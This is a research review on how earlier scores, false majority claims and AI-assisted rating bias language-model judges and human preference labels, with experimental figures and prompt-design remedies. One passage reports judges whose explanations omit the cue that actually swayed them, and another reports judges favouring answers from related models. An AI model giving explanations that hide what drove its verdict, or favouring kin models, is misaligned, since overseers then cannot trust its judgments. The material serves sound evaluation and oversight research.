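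A labelling project can follow these steps for disputed items and store the labels from both rounds. It should calculate inter-annotator agreement from the first round only, because agreement after discussion partly reflects who persuaded whom. If the discussion shows that people read a guideline differently, rewriting the guideline will do more good than changing the few labels they discussed.

Visible ratings are most likely to improve accuracy when the earlier raters know more than the later ones or have found something the later ones can check. A trainee can learn from an expert's labels, and someone searching a long document for names can start with those a colleague has already found. In both cases, the later rater's labels should not count as independent.

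## Keeping earlier scores and verdicts from swaying language-model judges

Many projects now use language models in place of human raters to score an answer, pick the better of two or check another model's label. A language-model judge keeps nothing from one request to the next, so an earlier verdict can reach it only through its prompt. Deleting the verdict from the prompt is therefore enough to get a blind label, whereas people in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept making an AI's errors after its labels were removed. But software often puts verdicts into prompts without anyone deciding that it should.

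Earlier scores can reach a judge through a revision loop. For example, a model writes a draft, a judge scores it out of 5, and any draft below 4 goes back for rewriting. The next request to the judge may include the attempt number and the previous score just because the program stores them with the text. In a moderation system, a cheap classifier may label each message before a stronger model reviews the label, which is dependent verification with a machine as the checker. Judges on a panel read each other's verdicts by design. The material being judged can also include a verdict, such as the number of votes under a forum answer.

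### False majorities

The first tests gave judges invented majority opinions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes two influential benchmarks. With CoBBLEr, Koo and colleagues (2024) tested for six biases, including a bandwagon effect, and found signs of bias in about 40% of all comparisons. CALM, by Ye and colleagues (2025), covers twelve biases by changing one thing in a prompt and checking whether the verdict changes. Its bandwagon cue is a sentence claiming that, for example, 90% of people believe one of the two answers is better.

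Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, added false claims that a majority favoured the wrong answer. On Emerton-DPO, a set of answer pairs with a known preferred answer, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%. Llama 3.3 fell from 75% to 19%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o fell only from 76% to 65%. Since the claimed majority was always wrong, the copying model gives copying rates of about 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 and 0.14 for GPT-4o.

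In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy to false majorities than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without the extended reasoning, on all four preference sets. This is evidence against their conclusion that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable. Reasoning seems to have reduced the loss, though not nearly enough.

False majorities lowered accuracy much less on exam questions with ten possible answers, where average accuracy fell by at most 4 percentage points in any subject. In chemistry it stayed at 50%, yet the judges changed 41% of their answers. Many of those changes were probably due to chance, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's output vary from run to run. Counting only changed verdicts cannot separate this random variation from the effect of the cue.

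Lukassen and colleagues send every original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts change without a cue. Suppose a judge changes 15 of 100 verdicts when the prompt claims a majority, and 9 of 100 when it gets the original prompt again. The excess, 15 − 9 = 6 per 100, estimates the cue's effect. It can slightly understate that effect, since chance sometimes reverses a verdict that the cue had changed. If chance and the cue act independently, the true figure in this example is about 7.

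They used 439 answer pairs from CALM and claimed majorities of 60% to 90%, always for the worse answer. They count a judge as biased only if the whole 95% interval for its excess lies above 5 per 100. Their judges included five language models from 2026 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. A typical typed decision model costs about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment. The first five rows below are language models and the last three are typed decision models:

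| Judge | Same verdict on repetition | Same verdict with false majority | Excess per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 97% | 1 (0 to 2) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 88% | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 92% | 5 (4 to 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96% | 90% | 6 (4 to 9) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 85% | 6 (3 to 9) |
| Clef Flash | 100% | 88% | 12 (9 to 15) |
| Perplexity Decider | 100% | 74% | 26 (22 to 30) |
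| Clef | 100% | 73% | 27 (23 to 31) |

Claude Haiku and Clef Flash each changed 12% of their verdicts, but most of Haiku's changes were noise, while the cue caused all of Clef Flash's.

None of the 2026 language models exceeds the threshold for bandwagon bias, 5 per 100, but only GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly below it. The intervals for the other four include 5, so their status is unclear. With a threshold of 2 per 100, three of those four would count as biased.

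Five of the eight typed decision models pass the threshold. The comparison with Qwen3.8-27B is especially informative because Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef were both built from that model. Something in the conversion made them more than four times as responsive to a false majority as the original. Lukassen and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was the extra training, the format of the request, the missing explanation or how the software reads off the verdict.

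The format matters for some models. Moving the majority claim out of the main text and into a separate field raised the share of verdicts that Clef kept from 73% to 93%. But Jev, another typed decision model, did slightly worse with the separate field, and seven of the eight models exceeded the bias threshold in that format, so labelling the claim as a separate note is not a general remedy.

Larger claimed majorities had more influence. A typical typed decision model kept 87% of its verdicts when the claimed majority against them was 60%, and 80% when it was 90%. For the 2026 language models, the figures were 93% and 89%.

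### Random scores from an earlier round

A claim about what most people think is easy to recognise as irrelevant. A score from an earlier round of the same evaluation looks more official. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested such scores on eight models, using 20 fixed texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

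- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules.
- The prompt also mentioned that the text was a revision.
- The prompt mentioned the revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

They ran each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four randomness settings and got 185,271 usable scores. The prior scores were unrelated to the texts, so following them could only make the judgments worse.

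Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first:

| Model | Average change in score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
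| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (within chance) | +4.2 (within chance) |

The effect for Claude varied a lot between texts, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25. In a revision loop, a judge like this would reject many drafts it would have passed without the old score, and each rejection would add another low score to the record. Every prior score in the experiment was below the pass mark, so the results cannot show whether a high prior score would have raised the ratings.

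Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested categories instead of scores, using 441 messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of those errors when it worked blind, but only 25 when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label and the revision data.

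The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. For these, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Under the copying model, GPT-4.1 copied roughly 47% of the classifier's real mistakes but only about 9% of the random ones. Part of the gap may be because the first group of messages was harder. But a classifier's mistakes are often more plausible than random wrong labels, so tests with random labels probably understate how many real errors a judge would copy.

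Showing only wrong labels also leaves the benefit of copying right ones unmeasured. The classifier was right on 49.7% of the 441 messages, and GPT-4.1 was right on 48.8% when it saw no label. By the formula λm + (1 − λ)h, copying the real labels would therefore hardly have changed overall accuracy, but it would have defeated the purpose of the review, which was to find the classifier's errors.

### Does the size of the old score matter?

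Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 rated one short story lower when shown a prior score, but they found no sign that its rating moved towards that score. If it had, a prior score of 1 should have lowered the rating more than a prior score of 3.9. The average rating was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision and 4.36 with a prior score. Without metadata, the model assigned a probability of 93% to 5 as the first digit of its score. With each of the four prior scores tested, including 1 and 3.9, it assigned a probability of almost 100% to 4.

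One explanation is that the judge responds to any score below 4 as a rejection by an earlier judge, whatever the number. But the first digit is a crude measure and would miss a moderate shift, such as one between 4.2 and 4.7, because both begin with 4.

When GPT-4.1 rated a summary, however, its rating rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, an anchoring index of 0.27. The near-flat response therefore comes from one story and one model, with partial support from a small Llama model, and does not hold for language-model judges in general.

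The design also cannot show how much of the fall came from the number itself, because the prompts with a prior score also contained an attempt number and a differently arranged block of metadata. Mentioning a revision alone lowered the story's score by 0.2, and "attempt 4" might lower it further, since it suggests three earlier failures. A test that isolates the score would need to keep the rest of the block and replace only the prior score with a number unrelated to quality, such as a file size.

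*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses a similar control for labels. Its judges compare pairs of summaries shown with no label, the true label, the reversed label or a placebo, which is an official-looking badge that carries no information. If the placebo moves verdicts as much as a real label does, the judge is responding to the presence of a label rather than its content.

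### Reconciling the two studies

Lukassen and colleagues found that current language models mostly resist a false majority, while Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a random score moved nearly every model they tried. One difference is that Lukassen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a generation newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest judge in the random-score experiment. But model age cannot fully explain the different results, because GPT-4o, from 2024, also had an excess of only 3 per 100 for false majorities.

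Whether the judge gives a score or a verdict probably matters too. A score can fall by 0.4 points without changing which of two answers the judge ranks higher, just as the anchors in the study of doctors shifted numerical estimates but not choices of treatment. The typed decision models report probabilities, which make such shifts visible. With a false majority, the median model's probability changed by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. The language models returned only a verdict, so similar shifts would have gone unnoticed.

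A prior score also seems more relevant than an anonymous majority, because it appears to come from the same procedure with the same rules. The majority has no obvious authority in an evaluation, so a judge that treats numbers as hints would have more reason to follow the score. Giving the same model both cues on the same texts could test this, but neither research group did.

The bandwagon results therefore do not show that a late-2026 model can safely read old scores, because Lukassen and colleagues did not test prior scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test the newer models, so a project that uses one as a judge in a revision loop needs to test how prior scores affect that judge on the project's own kind of text.

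### Warnings, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

A cheaper alternative to changing the software would be to tell the judge to ignore the old verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, and also tried asking it to analyse each criterion separately before deciding. Each cell below gives the result without metadata, then with the earlier score or wrong label:

| Instruction | Score for one summary | Classifier errors corrected | Accuracy on the other messages |
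|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 → 3.82 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 → 3.83 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% |
| Warning to ignore metadata | 4.50 → 4.04 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% |

With the warning, the wrong label no longer reduced accuracy (last column), but the summary's score fell by no less than before. Prior scores of 1 and 3.9 now had about the same effect, each lowering the rating by almost half a point. Anyone who compared only high and low prior scores would have concluded that the warning had solved the problem.

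Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop in the summary's score from 0.43 to 0.63 points. It helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors, but most of all when the prompt omitted the wrong label. In both message columns, the best result came from a prompt without the earlier label.

Wang and colleagues also found mixed results with false majorities. They tried three remedies: a system prompt warning against several biases, an instruction to check for bias, and five worked examples in which the majority was wrong. On Truthy-DPO, another preference set, average accuracy rose from 47% without a remedy to 57% with the instruction, 66% with the warning and 74% with the examples. On chemistry questions, the warning slightly lowered average accuracy. The examples raised Llama's accuracy from 43% to 81% but lowered GPT-4o's from 43% to 30%.

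The 74% is suspiciously high, since the same judges averaged only 64% on Truthy-DPO when they saw no majority claim. The examples may have improved their judging in general. They may also have taught the judges to pick whichever answer the majority supposedly disliked, which worked because the majority was always wrong. Judges with this habit would do badly when the majority is right, as real majorities often are. A fair test of any such remedy needs some items on which the displayed verdict is correct.

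Tapwal and colleagues propose that the judge first write notes on each criterion with supporting passages from the source, then assign scores using only those notes, and rank the summaries last. The judge may not edit the notes once it has started scoring. They report that this made verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to labels. However, a label that is in the prompt while the judge writes its notes can still affect which passages it selects, so the project should withhold the label at least until the notes are complete.

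### Debating panels and juries

Some projects use several models in the hope that they will correct each other. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Judging with Many Minds*) studied debates in which one model gives a verdict, a second criticises it, and the first then keeps or revises it, for up to three rounds. They ran each debate with and without a sentence about what most people prefer, and counted how often the final verdicts matched.

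In all nine model pairings and on both question sets, the verdicts matched less often after one round of debate than before it. With DeepSeek-V3 in both roles, for example, the match rate fell from 69% to 65% on CALM's answer pairs and stayed there. Further rounds recovered some of the loss in several pairings, but seldom all of it.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying the judges' biases. Debate could also make verdicts less stable in general, since the instructions encouraged the critic to disagree. The main results do not include reruns of each debate with nothing changed, so readers cannot calculate how much agreement fell beyond the normal variation between runs. Agreement also fell when the order or length of the answers changed, which fits either explanation.

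A second arrangement did better. Several models judged separately, and another model then chose the best judgment or wrote its own. Consistency was usually within about 2 percentage points of a single judge's, so the extra models did little harm, but they did not protect the verdict from a false claim about majority opinion that all of them had read.

In simple voting, judges don't see each other's verdicts, but extra votes add little if the judges make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model for several votes on each item and measured how strongly the errors were correlated. For Qwen3 models, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation, five votes with a correlation of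 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlation was around 0.7, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

Predictions that treated a jury's votes as independent typically missed its accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation between votes missed by less than 1. The smallest Qwen3 model is a less convincing example. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but a model that is wrong more than half the time should get worse with more independent votes.

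Mixing different models did not make their errors independent, but it may help against the false-majority cue. In Lukassen and colleagues' data, when one 2026 language model changed its verdict in the presence of this cue, another changed its verdict on the same prompt 16% of the time, compared with 9% on other prompts. Most of the changes were not shared, so a vote among different models would overrule many of them. The overlap was far larger for some other cues. When the researchers rewrote an answer in an emotional tone, a second judge changed its verdict in 81% of the cases where the first one had.

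Debates can also appear to improve accuracy for trivial reasons. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 32 percentage points when the smallest Qwen3 model debated GLM-5.1, a much stronger model from a different family. But their program recorded answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and it kept no record of how often this happened. Some of the gain could therefore have come from the program being able to read later verdicts. A project that uses debate should save every raw response and intermediate verdict, and note whether the program could read each verdict. The first-round verdicts are also the project's only blind labels, because the models give them before seeing each other's answers, like human panelists who answer before seeing each other's votes.

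### Explanations that leave out the cue

Searching a language-model judge's explanations for mentions of an earlier score would miss much of that score's influence. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers with invented labels for their source and date. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. Neither model mentioned a label in any explanation, and both gave reasons such as clarity and completeness instead.

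The prompt asked for only a brief reason, and source and date labels are not verdicts, so judges might mention an earlier score more often than they mentioned these labels. Other models have discussed such cues openly. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that the claimed 90% majority did not change its assessment, and chose the better answer. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often began with an independent comparison, then considered the majority claim and finally adopted it. An explanation that mentions the cue is useful evidence, but the lack of a mention does not show that the cue had no effect. Comparing verdicts with and without the cue is more reliable and takes little extra work.

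### What to strip from the prompt

The comparison needs three requests per item, two identical ones without the earlier verdict and one with it. With 439 items, as in the bandwagon test, that is 1,317 requests, or about $3.40 at the price Lukassen and colleagues paid for GPT-6.1 Sol. Their 95% intervals for the 2026 language models were 2 to 6 points wide, and with 100 items they would be about twice as wide. For scores, the project should compare the averages as well as the share of texts that pass, because a small shift near the pass mark can change many decisions.

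Even if the judge does well, most earlier verdicts have no reason to be in its prompt:

| In the prompt | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Earlier score or label | Remove it, and compare it with the new verdict afterwards |
| Attempt number or mention of a revision | Remove it |
| Vote counts and claims about what most people prefer | Remove them |
| Other judges' verdicts | Withhold them until each judge has given its own |
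| Names of the models that wrote the answers | Replace them with "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" |
| Source and date of an answer | Remove them unless the task depends on them |

Deleting earlier scores and verdicts from a judge's prompt can leave copies behind, because programs often insert the same information twice, for instance in a metadata block and in a summary of the conversation so far. It is safest to build the prompt from a short list of permitted fields, such as the question, the answer and the scoring rules, instead of deleting fields from a full record.

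Sometimes the judge needs information from an earlier round, such as when it must check whether a writer made the requested changes. The project can then use two separate requests. One gives the judge the list of changes and the new draft, without the old score, and asks only whether the draft includes the changes. The other gives it the new draft alone and asks for the quality score.

A verdict may also be part of the text under review, as when an answer claims that most experts agree with it. Deleting the claim would change what the judge is supposed to assess. The project can instead have the same judge assess the answer once with the claim and once without it, then pass the item to a person if the two verdicts differ.

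## Collecting preference data with an assisting model and training on the result

Preference raters often have to compare answers they cannot easily check, such as one that may contain a false date or a long program that may have a single bug. A rater with a few minutes and no specialist knowledge may choose whichever answer sounds better, and a reward model trained on such choices will give high scores to answers that sound good. Developers therefore give raters an assisting model, which may list possible flaws, look up evidence, draft a verdict or show a score for each answer.

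An early example was CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiqued other models' output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe its results as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

Showing annotators draft verdicts also brings anchoring into the training data, because a model is then trained on choices that the drafts swayed. That model may go on to write the drafts for the next round.

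### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine kinds of help for raters judging whether single sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. Preference raters choose between two answers instead, but they also have to judge accuracy whenever one of the answers may be false.

The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. On 1,918 sentences with gold labels, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help and 80.6% for a majority vote of five or six raters.

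People were still better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, and the AI was right on 60.5%. Using people's labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, slightly better than the AI alone.

The researchers then tested each kind of help on a separate group of about 70 raters, with a tenth group working unaided. These are some of the results for the 280 low-confidence sentences:

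| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64% (within chance) |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | Slightly lower (within chance) |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
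| Verdict, quotations and reasoning | 71% → 86% | Lower |

Only the quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The figures in the table imply about 67% for the unaided group, so the true gain may be larger. A rater can copy the verdict "inaccurate" but has to decide whether a quotation supports the sentence. The quotation can still be useful if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

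The test was unfavorable to the AI's verdicts, because the AI was right on only about 60% of these sentences. Copying the verdicts would have caused fewer errors on sentences where the AI was more confident.

When more raters labelled each sentence with the help of quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's labels for the remaining sentences gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using unaided raters. Some of that gain probably came from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round without quotations, the same combination of people and AI reached 90.3%.

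By that round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, which included the verdict and confidence, reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 27%. Teams that find assistance useful for new raters should therefore test it again once those raters have gained experience.

### A 2026 test on safety tasks

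In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested assistance on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and others whether a model was lying. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people, with three people answering each question in each condition.

In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. The order was random and the model's confidence was hidden. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The vote of three raters was right this often:

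| | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Candidate answers, Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| Smaller questions, Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Smaller questions, Gemini right | 78% | 89% |

Overall accuracy was similar without help (62.5%), with candidate answers (61.7%) and with smaller questions (64.5%). But the share of questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from about 13% to 7%. Human labels on these questions are the most valuable in a training set, because the model could not have supplied them.

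The copying model, applied to the votes, gives a copying rate of about 0.44 when Sonnet was wrong and 0.31 when it was right, so raters did not follow Sonnet more readily when it was right. Offering alternatives did not solve the problem either. In the lie-detection set, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was correct, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time. They could not see the ranking, so the wrong answer must have looked more convincing to them too.

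Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the assistance may not have caused all of the differences. The assistants also had no web search, while the standalone models they were compared with had it on two of the datasets. Still, raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions. If preference raters missed unsafe plans in the same way, training would reward some of those plans.

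Human corrections may be scarce to begin with. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgments improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points.

### Training on labels that the model influenced

A small extension of the copying model shows what happens over several rounds of training. Suppose raters repeatedly compare two kinds of answer, A and B, such as a short direct answer and a long cautious one. Blind raters would choose A in a share h of comparisons. The current model estimates this share as m and shows its estimate to raters. Raters who copy the display choose A with probability m, so with a copying rate of λ the share of recorded choices that favour A is

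λm + (1 − λ)h.

If the next model fits these records exactly, this share becomes its new estimate. Subtracting h from it leaves λ(m − h), so each round of training multiplies the model's error by λ. If blind raters choose A 60% of the time and the first model puts it at 90%, the initial error is 30 percentage points:

| Copying rate λ | Error after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
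| 0.3 | 9 points | 2.7 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.6 | 18 points | 10.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.9 | 27 points | 24.3 points | 17.7 points |

The error always fades as long as some decisions are independent, but with λ near 1 it could outlast the project.

The result is different if the screen shows only the answer the model prefers. If that is A, everyone who copies chooses A, and its share of the choices is λ + (1 − λ)h. If the project keeps only the majority label for training, A remains the model's answer whenever

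(1 − λ)h + λ > 0.5.

With λ = 0.3, a displayed answer A becomes the majority label if h exceeds about 0.29. Suppose 35% of blind raters would choose A. If the model displays A, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 54.5% of raters choose it, so a minority view becomes the label. The next model also displays A, and A becomes the label again. If the first model had displayed B, only 24.5% would have chosen A, and B would have become the label. For any h between about 0.29 and 0.71, the first model's answer permanently determines the outcome. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the displayed answer becomes the label even if no blind rater would choose it.

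Keeping every choice, as reward-model training usually does, is better than keeping only the majority label, but it does not remove the error. If 60% of blind raters prefer A and the screen shows A as the suggested answer, 72% of the recorded choices favour it, in this round and in every later one. In the usual reward-model formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.41 and a 72% preference to 0.94. A's advantage in the reward model's scores would therefore more than double, and training on those scores would push a model more strongly towards answers like A.

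These results depend on the assumptions that the copying rate is the same for every item and round, there are enough raters for chance to average out, every training label is new, and blind preferences never change. Reusing old labels slows the recovery. If the current model already fits half the labels in each training set, an error with λ = 0.3 falls to 65% of its previous size each round, rather than 30%.

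### What can keep an error alive

To save money, a project may ask people to review only the items on which the model is unsure. The model's confident verdicts then go into the training data unreviewed, which amounts to a copying rate of 1 for those items. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about. Sending only low-confidence sentences to people was the most accurate way to label that set, but it would leave those 125 or so errors, more than half of the total, in the training data.

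*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) proposes a milder version for preference data. It found that human raters agreed more with each other when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. It therefore suggests using fewer raters for those prompts and more for the ambiguous ones, which keeps some human judgment on every prompt. But raters who agree with each other may still disagree with the AI, so the remaining raters should not see its ratings.

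Anchoring raises agreement with the model, which may in turn increase trust in it. Suppose blind raters would match the model's verdict 70% of the time. With a copying rate of 0.3, they match it 79% of the time. If the project reports this figure as evidence that the model is good, raters may start to copy half the time, which raises agreement to 85%. At a copying rate of 0.7, agreement reaches 91%. If the copying rate rises this way over three rounds, a 30-point error in a displayed probability shrinks to 3.2 points, compared with 0.8 points if the rate stays at 0.3.

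No one seems to have tested this sequence in a labelling project. Beck and colleagues found a link between favourable attitudes to AI and undercorrection, which makes the sequence plausible, but they did not track anyone's trust over time.

Neither of these practices makes the original error larger. The error grows only if the new model exaggerates a tendency in its training data or people's own preferences change.

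### A bias that grew in training and spread to new people

Glickman and Sharot found both effects in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw groups of twelve faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

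The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65% of new groups as sad. Noise in the labels seems to explain the increase:

| Training labels | Share of new groups labelled sad, above the correct 50% |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 point |
| Correct, except for a 3-point lean towards sad | 3 points |
| People's answers, with a 3-point lean | 15 points |
| Random, with a 3-point lean | 50 points |

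When labels are random and 53% of them are "sad", the best single guess for every group is "sad". A classifier that always gives its best guess will therefore label every group "sad", which exaggerates a slight majority. Reporting a probability of 53% would avoid the exaggeration. This is another reason to be wary of displaying verdicts on matters of taste, where raters often disagree and the labels are noisy.

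Before using the classifier, new participants answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged each group of faces themselves, saw the classifier's answer and could change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers also became more biased, averaging 56.3% "sad" over the whole period with the classifier and 61.4% in the final block. Raters who answer before seeing the model's answer may therefore still learn its bias over time.

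This undermines the assumption that blind preferences stay fixed. In the earlier example, blind raters choose A 60% of the time and the model's estimate is 90%. If λ is 0.3 and blind preferences also move a tenth of the way towards the model's estimate each round, the preferences and the estimate converge at about 64%. Comparing the model with the same raters' blind labels would then show no error, because the raters' preferences had also shifted.

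Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so the experiment covered only one round of the loop. The task also differs from rating chatbot answers, because people saw the faces for half a second, whereas a preference rater can reread both answers. The bias spread less from person to person than from classifier to person. When people learned from other people's answers instead of the classifier's, they answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, about the same as the first group.

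### Raters who use chatbots without saying so

Even when a project hides its own model's verdict, annotators can use a chatbot to produce their labels. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on projects to improve OpenAI's models, whose work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers. Two of them said people had lost this work for using AI, and one admitted having used it. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. This is direct evidence that some contractors use AI in this kind of work, but the report gives no figure for how common it is.

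The available estimates come from other kinds of online work and vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk used language models to summarise texts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

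The 8% is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The researchers flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting looked suspicious, but could not confirm that they had used it. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people or groups may have filled in the survey repeatedly. The result is better evidence about that site than about crowdworkers in general.

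Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers with experience of studies that collect written answers, and 44 said they had seen answers written with a language model. This is a share of researchers, not of workers, and some researchers may have missed cases or suspected people wrongly.

Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference ratings than in written answers, because a rater who asks a chatbot whether to click A or B leaves no text behind. Speed is not a reliable sign either. Of the 44 researchers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a signal, but in Xu and Malkin's experiment the suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else (a difference that could be due to chance). Written reasons for each choice would give reviewers more to examine, though a chatbot can write those too.

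Secret chatbot use also spoils the blind labels that a project needs for comparison. In the example where blind raters choose A 60% of the time and the model estimates 90%, suppose some supposedly blind choices come from a chatbot that also chooses A 90% of the time. If 8% of the choices come from the chatbot, the measured share is 62%, which is close enough to 60%. If 84% do, the measured share is 85%, and the model's 30-point error appears to be only 5 points.

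One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices make the labels noisier, though they are not anchoring. In the experiment with faces, the classifier learned an exaggerated bias when the labels were noisy.

### Judges related to the training data

A model's preferences can also reach training data without being displayed to annotators. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether language-model judges favour "student" models trained on text from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer 30,000 prompts, trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the original models judge the students against each other.

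Their preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average across both teachers. If a student wins 62% of comparisons according to its teacher and 38% according to the rival's, the average is 50% and the excess is 12 points, or 24% of the average. The score is the mean for the two students:

| Teachers compared | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B |
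|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama were impartial. If the two models have similar preferences, each may favour the other's student as much as its own, which this score cannot detect.

Style and formatting seem to account for part of the effect. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score was 23.6% when the teacher itself was the judge and 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series. Bias tended to be greater on subjective questions than on those with a definite answer, such as mathematics questions.

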